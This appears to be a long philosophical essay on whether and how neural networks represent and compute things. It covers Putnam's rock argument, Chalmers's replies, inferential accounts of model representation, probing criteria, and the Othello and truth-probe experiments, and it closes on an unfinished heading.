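Chalmers replies that a system runs an automaton only if it passes through the right states in the right order and would also follow the same rules in other circumstances. A real traffic light that is red, for example, will next show red and amber together, however it came to be red.

The rock doesn't follow the rule in this sense. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:02, the rock would have cooled, and its state in the third minute might not have belonged to s3. Suppose also that the light has a fifth state, flashing amber, which it enters only after a power cut and which leads to red. There was no power cut, so we never labelled any state of the rock "flashing amber", and the grouping doesn't specify what would count as that state or what would follow it.

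Putnam had anticipated this sort of complaint and answered that claims about what would have happened depend on comparing possible worlds for similarity, which he considered too vague an idea to rely on. Chalmers points out that his own requirement is for a lawful connection, which involves no such comparison. The rock would have to go from "red" to "red and amber" in all or most situations where it was in "red".

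Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends the claim, weaker than Putnam's, that over a finite period every open system (one that its surroundings can affect) goes through the same sequence of states as an automaton on a particular run. Chalmers would accept that Putnam's method matches a single run. He denies that this is enough, since a videotape of someone's life could also go through the right sequence without thinking.

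The disagreement is hardest to settle for conscious experience. Chalmers mentions Tim Maudlin's question of how blocking an idle connection could change what someone is experiencing. Representation is less puzzling. Saying that BERT took "waltzes" for a verb implies that it would have answered differently if the activation had marked a noun. A record of one run can't support that claim, so what would have happened matters for representation, whatever we decide about experience.

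### Clocks, memories and parts

Chalmers then shows how to repair Putnam's argument. Suppose an object contains a clock, which passes through a series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. We label the clock's successive states "red", "red and amber", "green" and so on if the dial is at 1, and "flashing amber", "red", "red and amber" and so on if it is at 2. The dial is actually at 1, but if it had been at 2, the object would have started in "flashing amber" and gone on to "red". These labels make every claim about what would have happened true, and many ordinary objects contain something that can serve as a clock and a dial.

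Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind, because they can only follow a fixed path. Suppose we add an input, so that the light stays green until a pedestrian presses a button and then turns amber. One afternoon, someone presses the button during the third minute, so we label the clock's third state "green" and its fourth "amber". If nobody had pressed the button, the light should have stayed green, but the clock would still have moved to the state labelled "amber", so the clock and dial no longer implement the automaton.

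However, an object that also keeps a record of all its inputs can pass. Each sequence of inputs leaves it in a different physical state, and we can give each state whatever label the automaton requires. As long as the object produces the right outputs, it counts as running any automaton with those outputs. Chalmers illustrates this with a machine that outputs zero whatever number it receives, and another that works out whether the number is prime and then outputs zero either way. If we give the simple machine a dial and a list of its past inputs, it counts as testing for primes. Even if its labelled states would change as the automaton requires for every possible input, the machine may not be testing anything.

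Chalmers's remedy is to describe a system's states as having parts. In what he calls a combinatorial state automaton, a state is a list of values, and a rule for each item determines its next value from the present ones. To run such an automaton, a physical system must have a separate component for each item, and the components must affect one another as the rules require. Chalmers thinks these requirements make the automaton much harder to find in an arbitrary object.

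The extra condition separates the network that adds modulo 113 from a lookup table that gives the same answers. The table would need 12,769 entries, one for each pairing of the 113 possible first numbers with the 113 possible second numbers. With a record of its inputs and a dial, it might count as running the network's algorithm under the weaker conditions. But the network contains quantities that behave like the cosine and sine of each number, and changing one of them would change the answer in a way that can be predicted from the trigonometric identities. Neither the table nor a rock contains anything that corresponds to these quantities.

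### May we group states however we like?

A simpler objection to Putnam is that his groupings are unnatural. All that s3 and s7 have in common is that we decided to call them both "green". Chalmers doesn't rely on this objection, because he sees no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could support it. If having a mind is an objective matter, it can't depend on which groupings strike us as natural.

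Even so, his own remedy limits how we may group states. He requires each component to occupy its own region of the system, though he allows that other conditions might serve. This requirement is too strict for many claims about neural networks, because researchers usually look for quantities along directions in the activations, and several directions can share the same units. Relaxing the requirement to allow directions restores some of the freedom to group states as we like. If we allow any grouping of activations, however complicated, we may be close to Putnam's rock again, which is why the choice of alignment map matters so much in experiments.

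One way to tell whether a grouping has gone too far is to check whether we must work out the answer before we can read it off the object. To say whether the rock is in "green" at 12:06, we have to know the time and where the traffic light would be in its cycle. With a calculator, by contrast, we can learn a sum we don't know by reading the display.

### Does the interpretation explain a capacity?

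Robert Cummins, whose work in the 1980s shaped Egan's treatment of adding machines, holds that we interpret a device to explain what it can do. An adding machine, for example, displays the right sum for any two numbers we enter. We explain how a physical device can do this by interpreting its keys and displays as numbers and showing that, under this interpretation, the physical process leads from any two numbers to their sum. The interpretation is justified because it connects the physical process with the machine's capacity to add.

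We could also interpret the rock as adding. Suppose its state in the first minute stands for 2, its state in the second for 3, and its state in the third for 5. But the rock can't add, so there is no such ability for this interpretation to help explain. We can't give it 4 and 9 and get an answer. To interpret it as adding them, we must supply the sum ourselves. Similarly, nobody can use Searle's wall to write a letter.

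Cummins's demand excludes most of the same cases without requiring the states to be natural. It wouldn't exclude the machine that outputs zero and supposedly tests for primes if we described the machine's capacity only by its outputs, so we still need Chalmers's condition on parts for that case. The demand also doesn't guarantee a single interpretation, since a system can have more than one capacity.

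### A gate that computes both AND and OR

Arguments like Putnam's are meant to establish triviality, the conclusion that every reading of every system is allowed. If so, we would learn nothing about a system from being told that it adds. Indeterminacy is a milder problem, in which a few readings remain after we exclude the rest. We would then learn something from being told that the system adds, though less than we might have hoped.

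The electrical gate that Shagrir used against Egan is an example of indeterminacy. The table shows its two interpretations, with 4 volts as the low voltage and 7 volts as the high one.

| Inputs (volts) | Output (volts) | If 7 volts means "true" | If 4 volts means "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 4 | false, false → false | true, true → true |
| 4 and 7 | 7 | false, true → true | true, false → false |
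| 7 and 4 | 7 | true, false → true | false, true → false |
| 7 and 7 | 7 | true, true → true | false, false → false |

The third column is the truth table for OR, which is true when at least one input is true. The fourth is the truth table for AND, which is true only when both are. Both readings fit the voltages equally well. Searle reports Ned Block as saying that, in gates that use 4 and 7 volts, we assign "1" to one voltage only by convention.

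But we can't read the gate however we like. Two inputs and one output allow 16 truth tables. A single convention for all the wires gives us only AND and OR, and letting each wire have its own convention gives us eight tables. None of the eight is "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one input is true. To read the gate that way, we would have to let 7 volts on the output wire mean "true" in some rows and "false" in others, which would be Putnam's method of choosing a new label for each occasion.

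The same outputs also count as errors on both readings of the gate. Suppose the inputs are 4 and 7 volts and a faulty gate outputs 4 volts. It should have output 7 volts, which means "true" on the OR reading and "false" on the AND reading. AND and OR are two ways of labelling one pattern of causes and effects, so a departure from the pattern is an error under both labels. The frog's case is different, because snapping at a lead pellet is a mistake on the "fly" reading but not on the "small dark moving thing" reading.

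Searle concedes that a stricter definition of computation, one that includes causal relations among the program's states, could probably avoid the conclusion that a wall runs WordStar. His deeper objection is that being a "1" or a "0" isn't a physical property. On his view, a computer is anything whose states someone can treat as symbols, so pigeons trained to peck in the right order could be one. They couldn't be a carburettor, because a carburettor has to produce a certain physical effect. He infers that whether something computes always depends on an observer.

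The gate example supports part of this. Whether the gate computes AND or OR seems to depend on how someone uses or describes it. But the output is at 4 volts only when both inputs are, and that doesn't depend on any observer. If "this gate computes AND or OR, depending on the convention" is just a way of stating that fact, then the observer chooses only the label. Searle could reply that this turns computation into ordinary causation under another name, and Egan might accept that.

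### Which problem does Egan face?

Egan's view avoids triviality as long as her limits on interpretation hold. She would not let us interpret the rock as adding, because that would not explain any capacity the rock has. Indeterminacy remains, and it is more serious for some systems than for others.

The network that adds modulo 113 is like the gate. Someone could relabel its 113 symbols and describe it as multiplying. Swapping the inputs leaves the answer unchanged under any relabelling that uses the same scheme for both inputs and the answer. No such relabelling makes the network subtract, because order matters in subtraction. If the network responds to 70 and 60 with the symbol for 18, it has made a mistake whether we describe it as adding or multiplying.

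Egan's computational theory can supply the missing limits on interpretation because it describes how each part of the network affects the answer. The limits have to come from those causal facts, because if they came from the mathematical description alone, somebody could interpret a rock as fitting that description.

No known algorithm supplies such limits for the rain feature, so several possible contents remain. These contents differ in more than wording, because when the diarist invents a storm, "rain-words are likely next" is true even though "it is raining" is false. The feature still can't be read as representing just anything, because the purpose of an explanation only determines which content we pick from a short list and can't add to that list.

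However, the list stays short only if we hold the vehicle fixed. A researcher who can choose any direction in the activations can find one that correlates with almost anything, so Egan has to rely on her requirement that the system use the state. We need experiments to find out whether the system uses a given direction.

### When the whole model is the representation

Philosophers of science face a similar problem about models that people use. The US Army Corps of Engineers built a hydraulic scale model of San Francisco Bay, and its users could learn how water flows in the bay by watching it flow in the model. Philosophers call this surrogative inference, drawing conclusions about one thing by reasoning about another. On Suárez's inferential account, a model represents a target only if it is directed at that target and allows users to draw such inferences about it. The model doesn't have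 to resemble its target, and the inferences don't have to be true, so a bad model can still represent.

This invites the objection that anyone can use anything to draw inferences about anything else. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, imagines someone using a map of Lisbon to navigate Brussels. If the user's intention decided what the map represents, it would be a very inaccurate map of Brussels, but we would naturally say the person is misusing a map of Lisbon. Ruyant therefore holds that a model represents whatever people should use it to draw inferences about, according to the norms for its appropriate use. These norms may come from the model's makers or from established practice. Ruyant finds a similar idea in Suárez, who requires that people introduce the model into a practice with norms. The norms limit what can represent what, much as causal organisation limits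 what the rock can compute.

Ruyant then asks what a large language model represents. If resemblance determined the answer, the natural candidate would be the structure of a language, and there is some evidence for it. Christopher Manning and colleagues found that the distances between the vectors for a sentence's words match the distances between those words in linguists' diagrams of its grammar. But a model also contains many facts, such as Pluto's removal from the list of planets in 2006, and habits that developers added through fine-tuning, and no single thing has a structure that resembles all of this.

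On Ruyant's view, a language model represents a class of appropriate linguistic production. Developers decide what belongs to the class when they filter insults out of the training data, favour text that resembles Wikipedia, and fine-tune the model to be a helpful assistant. When the model completes "Venus is a" with "planet", its output stands for the English word, not directly for a kind of astronomical object. Someone who talks to a chatbot is therefore imagining a conversation and using the model to work out how it would go. The imagined text may later become real, for example when someone sends an email the model drafted.

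One of Ruyant's reasons for denying that the model represents the world directly is that some tokens are only pieces of words, and parts of words don't stand for parts of things. This reason seems weak, because the letters of a printed word don't stand for parts of things either, yet an astronomy book is about planets. Ruyant also points out that developers train these models on text and call them language models. But developers also offer them as a way to get answers about the world, and many people use them for that, which Ruyant regards as misuse that vendors encourage. If makers and established practice set the norms, though, it is hard to see why what these developers offer and how people use it shouldn't count.

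Ruyant also says that we shouldn't regard a model's tendency to invent facts as a defect, because its developers didn't design it to be accurate about the world. This is hard to reconcile with training that rewards truthful answers. His own account suggests a better description, since he allows that factual standards help determine which texts are appropriate. A false answer about Poland's capital would then be an error, because it isn't the kind of text the model is supposed to produce.

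His conclusion is compatible with the claim that a feature inside the model represents rain. It concerns what people may use the whole model to learn about, while the claim about the feature concerns how the model works. Similarly, a barometer on a wall could represent the weather to its owner, whatever we say about its parts.

### A representation whose parts stand for nothing

A map of Lisbon represents the city partly because its parts represent parts of the city. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, argues that deep networks generally represent things differently. He separates a relational sense of "representation", in which a model stands for a target, from a functional sense, and thinks people often confuse the two. He accepts that deep networks represent their targets in the relational sense, but holds that they do so largely as wholes. He sees no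 good reason, in general, to think that we can divide such a representation into stable local parts with meanings of their own.

Duede's claim is general, so the addition network doesn't refute it. That network is small, and it looks like an exception because researchers know its algorithm and have found what its parts do. In a large model, if a probe can read latitude from a direction, that is some evidence that the direction is a meaningful part. We would still need to know whether the direction keeps that meaning across different inputs and whether the model uses it.

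If Duede is right, we have fewer ways to check an interpretation of a network. An interpretation of a map has to fit the streets, the river and the stations, and a mismatch with any of them would prove it wrong. But if no part of a network has a meaning of its own, we can only check whether the whole network gives correct answers.

Kieval, in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, thinks this is a problem for inferential accounts such as Suárez's. With a simple mathematical model of foxes and rabbits, which has one variable for the number of each, a biologist can ask what would happen if rabbits bred faster, change the relevant number and follow the consequences. Kareem Khalifa and colleagues use "characterisation" to mean interpreting a model's parts in light of what we know about the target, and they make it a condition of justified surrogative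 inference. Kieval argues that scientists who apply a standard, general-purpose network to their data skip this step and accept the prediction the network calculates.

An inferentialist who holds that surrogative inference requires characterisation must accept that many successful scientific tools represent nothing. If instead any use of one thing to draw conclusions about another is enough, these networks qualify, but Kieval thinks the idea of representation then risks becoming trivial. Smoke, for example, would represent fire to anyone who inferred fire from smoke.

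Calling this result "trivial" is slightly misleading. If Putnam's argument works, every object runs every automaton, but even on the loosest inferential account, not every object represents every target, provided that the inferences need some justification. For example, a network trained on weather records gives us good reason to expect rain tomorrow, and a rock doesn't. But the loose account no longer distinguishes a representation from a mere sign, which is a real weakness because that difference was one of the things we wanted an account of representation to explain.

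Kieval proposes a middle course, in which scientists build what they know about a target into a network's design, even if they can't interpret its parts after training. His example is AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Its design requires the estimated distances between amino acids to obey the triangle inequality, so the distance from A to C can't be greater than the distances from A to B and from B to C combined. An unconstrained network might estimate these distances as 10, 3 and 4, which no three points in space could have. Kieval calls such design choices "indirect characterisation", and says they give scientists some reason to think that the network has learned structure that the target really has.

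This is a sensible reason to trust one network more than another, but it may not show that only one of them is a representation. Kieval says that a general-purpose design gives scientists weaker grounds for their inferences, which is a difference of degree, but he also says that networks function as scientific representations only when their design includes such knowledge, which is a difference in kind. A general-purpose network may also predict new data well, and good predictions can justify an inference too. To defend the claim about kind, he would need to explain why built-in knowledge can make a network a representation when a record of good predictions can't.

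Kieval thinks probes and interventions wouldn't replace characterisation. They might show that a weather network uses information about humidity, but that wouldn't necessarily give meteorologists a model they could reason with. The same finding would matter much more to someone asking whether the network's own states represent humidity. Kieval says that the network, not the scientist, uses those internal representations.

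## How can a claim that a network represents something be tested?

To find out whether a network uses a direction in its activations, we have to change an activation along that direction and see whether the output changes. But the output can change for many reasons, so we also need to know what the intervention did to the information in the activation. Harding covers both points with three criteria. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and an individual activation could misrepresent the property. She turns each criterion into an experiment with probes.

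### What a probe's success guarantees

Let Z be a word's part of speech, with the labels "noun" and "verb", and let h be an activation. The entropy H(Z) measures how uncertain the label is. It is 1 bit if the two labels are equally likely and 0 if one of them is certain. H(Z | h) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know the activation. The mutual information is the difference between them:

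I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h).

For a real network, nobody can calculate H(Z | h) directly, because that would take the true probability of each label for every possible activation. A probe estimates those probabilities. Its loss on a word is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct label, and its expected loss is

H(Z | h) + D,

where D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. D is never negative, so the expected loss is at least H(Z | h). It follows that

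I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − expected loss.

Suppose a test set contains 500 nouns and 500 verbs, and simplify the activation to a single number that is either high or low. It is high for 450 of the verbs and 50 of the nouns ("waltzes" among them), and low for the rest. Without the activation, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about a word's part of speech. With it, one label is 90% likely, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the activation carries 0.53 bits of information about part of speech. Subtracting a probe's expected loss from 1 bit gives a lower bound on that information. An underconfident probe that gives the likelier label 80% has an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.32 + 0.1 × 2.32, or 0.52 bits, so the bound is 0.48 bits. An overconfident probe that gives it 99% has an expected loss of 0.68 bits, which lowers the bound to 0.32.

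A poor probe can make the guarantee too low but never too high. So a successful probe shows that the information is present, but a probe may fail just because it is a bad one. The guarantee is based on expected loss, which researchers have to estimate from words they didn't use to train the probe.

However, carrying information about a property is a weak requirement. An activation preserves most of the information in the sentence, and a powerful probe could compute the part of speech itself from that information. This is one reason researchers compare their results with baselines such as untrained networks.

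### Removing a property and nothing else

Harding tests for use by making an activation less informative about a property and checking whether the answer gets worse. The difficulty is that an activation is informative only relative to some way of reading it, and we don't know how the later layers read it. Harding therefore uses probes as stand-ins for those layers. An intervention a, which turns one activation into another, removes some of the information about a property if

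H(g(a(h(s)))) > H(g(h(s)))

for every successful probe g in a set of plausible ones. That is, all of these probes must become less certain about the label. Take a sentence that BERT judges correctly and in which "songs" is a noun. If a probe gives "noun" 90% before the intervention and 60% after it, its entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.97 bits, which is enough.

The condition covers every plausible probe because a network may store the same information twice. Suppose two of the numbers in an activation both track part of speech. Scrambling one would make a probe that reads it fail, but BERT's later layers might still use the other. BERT's answer then wouldn't change, and we would wrongly conclude that BERT doesn't use part of speech.

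A probe is plausible if it resembles what the later layers could compute. If those layers were linear, for example, only linear probes would qualify. Among equally successful probes, Harding prefers the simplest. She does not specify exactly which probes count as plausible, and suggests that researchers train many such probes and treat them as a sample.

The intervention must also leave the network's information about other properties intact. In the sentence "The man with the children ___ at us", BERT correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". Researchers might remove the information that "man" is singular and find that BERT now rates both verbs equally. But if the intervention also scrambled BERT's information about which noun is the subject, the result wouldn't show that BERT was using number. Harding therefore requires that probes for every other property give roughly the same predictions as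 before. Researchers can't check every property, so in practice they must choose those that figure in some plausible explanation of the behaviour.

Existing methods only partly meet these conditions. Iterative nullspace projection, for example, trains a linear probe, removes the information it uses, and repeats this with new probes until no linear probe succeeds. A nonlinear probe may still succeed afterwards. The method also removes as much information as it can, although Harding's condition requires only some loss of certainty, and this makes it more likely to damage other properties.

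### Correcting a mistake

To test for misrepresentation, researchers move the activation towards the truth and check whether the answer improves. If p is the true distribution over the labels, the intervention must satisfy

D(p || g(a(h(s)))) < D(p || g(h(s)))

for every successful and plausible probe, again without disturbing other properties. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and when a word is certainly a noun, it is just −log₂ of the probability that the probe gives to "noun". Suppose this probability is 10% for "waltzes" before the intervention and 70% after it. The divergence falls from 3.32 to 0.51 bits. If BERT then finds "John danced waltzes across the room" more likely to be grammatical, the activation had misrepresented "waltzes".

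With only two labels, one intervention can both remove and correct information. If the probe's probability of "noun" for a noun rises from 10% to 40%, the probe becomes less certain but closer to the truth. Suppose BERT's answer improves. By Harding's definitions, the activation misrepresented the word, yet BERT wasn't using the information on this sentence, because removing it did no harm. This is odd, because information can mislead a network only if the network uses it. The natural remedy is to establish use on sentences that the network gets right before turning to its mistakes. Pushing the activation further also helps. At 95% "noun", the probe is more certain than it was at the start, so the intervention no longer counts as removing information.

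Cameron Yetman, in *Representation in large language models*, leaves misrepresentation out of his criteria because an accurate representation can lead to failure and an inaccurate one to success. A driver who always holds a perfect map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while a driver who stays on the highways will do well with a map that has only the highways right. The first case is no problem for Harding's test, since the map contains no error to correct. In the second, correcting the side streets wouldn't affect how well the driver does, so the map wouldn't count as misrepresenting them for this task. Yetman sees this dependence on a task as a drawback, because a map of Toronto should help explain how someone gets from any part of the city to any other. The drawback seems acceptable when the aim is to explain one particular mistake.

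### A network that learned Othello

The best-known experiments of this kind use the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the current colours of the discs, but a transcript lists only the squares where the players moved.

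In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer to continue transcripts of Othello games. It had eight layers and started with random weights, and nothing in its input indicated that the board's squares form a grid. One version learned from human championship games and another from 20 million games of random legal moves. On games it hadn't seen, the random-move version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network.

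Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from an activation whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, with error rates of at least 20.4%, but probes with one hidden layer did very well. To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues chose a square and adjusted the activation until the probe's output for that square changed to a different state. An altered square could revert at the next layer, so they repeated the adjustment across five layers. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal moves among the predictions and legal moves missing from them. They ran 1,000 cases in which the altered board could arise in a real game and 1,000 in which it couldn't.

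Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) studied the same network in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* and found that linear probes succeed if the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty", with "mine" being the colour of the player about to move. They could then change a square's encoded state just by adding a vector to the activations.

The table gives the main results. The baseline for the interventions is the number of errors in the network's original predictions when they are scored against the altered board.

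| Experiment | Errors | Comparison | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: nonlinear probe for black, white or empty | 1.7% of squares | 26.2% with an untrained network | Information |
| Nanda and colleagues: linear probe for mine, yours or empty | 0.4% of squares | 25.2% with the labels black, white and empty | Information |
| Li and colleagues: altering a square, possible boards | 0.12 moves per case | 2.68 | Use |
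| Li and colleagues: altering a square, impossible boards | 0.06 moves per case | 2.59 | Use |
| Nanda and colleagues: changing a disc's colour | 0.10 moves per case | 2.72 | Use |
| Nanda and colleagues: erasing a disc | 0.02 moves per case | 2.73 | Use |

The choice of words matters because a linear probe can't translate "mine" into "black" or "white", even though anyone who knows whose turn it is can. Let c be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let t be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is "mine" when the product m = ct is 1. Recovering the colour takes another multiplication, c = mt. A linear probe can only add up weighted numbers, so it can't calculate this product even if the activation contains both m and t. A probe with a hidden layer can, which explains why Li and colleagues needed one.

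The linear result matters for Harding's set of plausible probes because each layer begins by applying linear maps to the activation. A linear probe is therefore a more plausible approximation of what the layers do than a more flexible probe is.

Harding's test for use makes the probes less certain, whereas these interventions replace one definite state of a square with another. The interventions give better evidence of use, because the output changes in the specific way one would expect from the altered board. The results are also some evidence that they didn't disturb the other squares, since that would probably have produced more wrong moves.

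The network only partly meets the criterion of misrepresentation. After an intervention, it makes moves that suit the altered board and may be illegal in the actual game, so a wrong state can lead to a wrong answer. But researchers created those errors. To test for misrepresentation directly, they could take the network's own illegal moves, look for squares that the probe reads wrongly, correct the network's state for those squares and see whether the move becomes legal. The championship version would suit this test because it makes an illegal prediction about once in every 19 moves.

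### Does the network represent the board, or follow many local rules?

A sceptic could explain the results by supposing that the network has learned many local rules, each covering a few squares, rather than a representation of the board. One rule might be that if the last move was at C4, and D4 and E4 are both occupied, then D4 has probably just changed colour. Another might be that an empty square with opposing discs on most sides is usually a legal move. Each rule would be right only in some circumstances, but a probe could add up their results to recover most of the board.

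Some findings of Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network does not always work out the complete board before finding legal moves. If it did, a probe should be able to read the board at an earlier layer than the moves. This usually happens early in a game. From about the thirtieth move, however, the correct moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board, and this becomes more common as the game goes on. The pattern persisted when Nanda and colleagues required only 90% of the squares to be right, or only the squares needed to make each move legal. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough near the end, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves.

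But the network still uses the state of the board late in the game. When Nanda and colleagues altered squares after the thirtieth move, the predictions followed the altered board, with 0.112 errors per case, down from 1.988 without the intervention. They propose that the network contains several mechanisms for finding legal moves, or that it starts with a rough answer and uses the board to refine it.

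The network has only eight layers and a game may have 60 moves, so it also can't update the board move by move as a person would. It might instead combine many separate clues about each square. Nanda and colleagues found one such clue, a direction that marks the discs that have just changed colour. When they reversed it for one disc and scored the network's predictions against the board with that disc changed, the average error fell from 1.686 to 0.486 moves. They also worked out how the network identifies empty squares. The attention heads in the first layer pass on which squares players have used, and a linear probe's accuracy at detecting empty squares rises from 76.8% before this step to 98.9% after it.

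The two readings are partly compatible. Harding's criteria concern what information an activation carries and how later layers use it. They apply regardless of whether a single procedure or many local rules produced the activation. Some local rules could set activations that encode the state of each square, and others could use those activations to find legal moves. The activations would then pass the tests for information and use. The local-rules reading does undermine the larger claim that the network has a single model of the game from which it derives its moves.

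The impossible boards are evidence against a version of the sceptical view that explains the network's predictions only by patterns in the transcripts. No legal game leads to such a board, so no transcript could show what usually follows it, yet the network still predicted legal moves. Rules about neighbouring squares could explain this, but only if they depend on the states of the squares. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) examines the question using other probing methods and several language models. This is useful because almost all of these figures come from one small network.

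### Yetman's argument against look-up tables

Some critics hold that language models merely retrieve memorised patterns. Yetman treats this as the main alternative to the view that they process representations. A look-up table can't answer a question that isn't on its list. For example, a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 doesn't include the answer to 13 × 12.

To see whether their network had memorised games, Li and colleagues removed every game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, from the training data. A network trained on the remaining games predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time in tests that included the missing games. Yetman infers that it wasn't looking up its answers. The result is strong evidence against a table of whole games but weaker evidence against a table of positions, because different sequences of moves can lead to the same position,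 as Li and colleagues point out. To use a table of positions, though, the network would first have had to work out the position from the moves, because it never received positions as inputs.

Yetman's other example comes from a 2022 study by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick. They gave a language model 60 pairs of colour codes and colour names from one part of the spectrum, then asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. When they rotated the whole colour space, so that each code had a new name but the relations among the colours stayed the same, accuracy was 36%. When they assigned the names at random, accuracy fell to 13%. The rotated pairs are unlikely to occur in the training data, so memory alone is a poor explanation for the model's accuracy on them.

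An opponent might reply that a language model is a fuzzy table, which groups similar inputs together. A fuzzy English–French table with no entry for "kitty" could still return *chaton*, because "kitty" shares pairs of letters with "kitten". Yetman answers that the groups in such a table would themselves represent features of the input. This saves his conclusion but makes it less interesting, since a group of similarly spelled words contains no information about cats. He accepts this limit and takes no position on whether models represent the world or only text.

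Yetman thinks we have to look inside a system to establish that it represents something, because flexible behaviour can have other explanations. He imagines Maha, who collects her children from school by a route she has never taken before. She may have a map, but she may instead have tried every road, or followed a habit of turning right that happens to work in her town. Yetman sets four conditions for representation: an internal state must carry information about a feature, the system must be able to exploit that information, exploiting it must enable robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state must play a causal role in that behaviour. He thinks the probes and interventions on the Othello network show that it meets all four.

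This is a better argument than the one that rules out look-up tables, because a network that followed the local rules could handle new games without containing either a table of games or a unified model of the board. Yetman could again reply that the rules respond to features such as "D4 is occupied", and that the network must represent those features. He also accepts that robustness depends on the environment, just as Maha's habit works only in some towns. So whether following a rule of thumb for the last few moves counts as representing the board depends partly on how wide a range of positions we want to explain.

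### Truth and belief

Researchers have used the same methods to look for states that mark a statement as true. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann trained probes on the activations of LLaMA 30b, an early open language model, using six sets of true and false statements. According to Yetman, the probes were right between 72.2% and 97.3% of the time. But they did much worse on negated versions of the same statements, and some did worse than chance, even when the training data included other negated statements.

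A probe that was right about 90% of ordinary statements but ignored the word "not" would be right about only 10% of the negated ones. The probes' below-chance score may therefore mean that they detected something that usually accompanies truth, such as a resemblance to sentences people commonly write. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in Germany" are both true, but few people have reason to write the second.

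By Harding's criteria, the activations carry information about truth in the original sets, because anything that correlates with truth carries some. The failure on negated statements shows that the probes hadn't separated truth from features that usually correlate with it. Yetman replies that an indirect correlation can still be useful, since early visual areas of the brain respond to patterns on the retina and later areas use those responses to detect objects. But that example depends on what the later areas do, so we also need evidence of how a language model uses its activations.

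Herrmann and Levinstein have since proposed four conditions for attributing beliefs to a language model from its internal states. The states should be accurate on matters the model is in a position to know. They should be coherent, so that if a state assigns 95% to a statement, the state for its negation assigns about 5%. They should be uniform, so that the same method of reading them works across subjects such as chemistry and geography. Finally, the model should use them in producing text as one would expect it to use beliefs. Yetman thinks the first three conditions belong to an account of belief in particular, and that the fourth needs to specify a causal role and the behaviour it supports.

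The negated statements are a problem for coherence and probably for uniformity too. Use is harder to test for a belief than for the state of an Othello square, because a belief should affect many answers. Suppose a model treats "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as true. If researchers corrected the internal state responsible, the model should also stop putting the Australian parliament in Sydney. If only its answer about the capital changed, the researchers would have found something that controls one answer rather than a belief.

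### States that a model can put into words

Researchers could also ask a model to describe one of its own states and apply Harding's criteria to its report. If the model reports "rain" when its rain feature is active and not otherwise, the report works like a probe and is evidence that the feature carries information. Unlike an ordinary probe, the report is produced by the model's own layers, so researchers don't have to guess whether those layers could extract the information. But this shows only that the model can use the feature to answer questions about itself. To show that it also uses the feature to predict "umbrella", researchers would have to change the feature and see whether the prediction and the report change together.

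In a 2024 experiment that Yetman describes, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found a feature of Claude 3 Sonnet that was active for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held it at ten times its original value, the model wrote about the bridge unprompted and even described itself as the bridge. Raising a feature for brain science changed the model's answer about which science is most interesting from physics to neuroscience. Both features clearly affect what the model writes. But Harding warns that moving an activation far from its usual values can produce strange behaviour, and a tenfold increase may well do so. The model's description of itself as the bridge is therefore poor evidence of what the feature does at ordinary strength. Smaller changes, with checks on other features, would be better evidence that the model uses the feature.

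### Real content, or a gloss that is well earned?

Even if a state passes every test, a follower of Egan can accept all the evidence and describe it without mentioning content. Adding a certain vector to the Othello network's activations changes the moves it predicts, and this is a causal fact about a vehicle. "This square is mine" is a helpful gloss on that fact, and the experiments show that it is a good one because it predicts what happens even on boards that no game could reach. Egan could add that people must choose the property, the task and the standard for a good answer in each test. Harding herself says that passing is a matter of degree, and that the threshold for calling something a representation should depend on what we want to explain.

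Someone who thinks that a real relation fixes content can reply that people choose which labels to test, but the network's states determine whether a probe finds them. Researchers tried "black" and "white" first because those labels seemed natural, and the linear probes failed. The Othello network is also an unusually clear case on Shea's theory. Training rewarded it for predicting moves in games where only legality mattered, and legality depends on the state of the board. The reward didn't depend on a rater's beliefs about the board. So the correlation between the network's states and the squares seems to explain its success directly, and on Shea's theory the states represent the squares for that reason, not because it is convenient for us to describe them that way.

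The evidence is less complete for a structural account. Li and colleagues found that the weights of their probes, when plotted, form a shape rather like the board's grid, with neighbouring squares close together. The plot's layout corresponds to the board's, but altering one square at a time doesn't test whether the network uses the distances between squares in that layout.

The tests are most useful to both camps when two proposed contents, such as "rain-words are likely next" and "it is raining", predict different effects for some intervention, because an experiment can then favour one of them. Sometimes no intervention can change the information about one property without changing the information about the other. Harding allows that it may then be indeterminate which property the activations represent. In such cases, Egan would choose whichever description suits the explanation, while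 a teleosemanticist would consult the training history.

Nanda and colleagues give an example that fits Egan's view, in which a network calculates gravity and has a neuron that tracks the square of the distance between two objects. We could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, and they suggest that which feature is natural may depend on the observer. A realist about content can accept this example, because the two descriptions fit the same cases and would count the same states as mistakes. The disagreement with Egan matters more when the candidate contents would count different states as mistakes, as "fly" and "small dark moving thing" do for the frog. The realist then needs a fact that makes one verdict correct, and Harding's tests can supply one only relative to a task that somebody has already chosen.

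## Can the tests be passed by networks that represent nothing?

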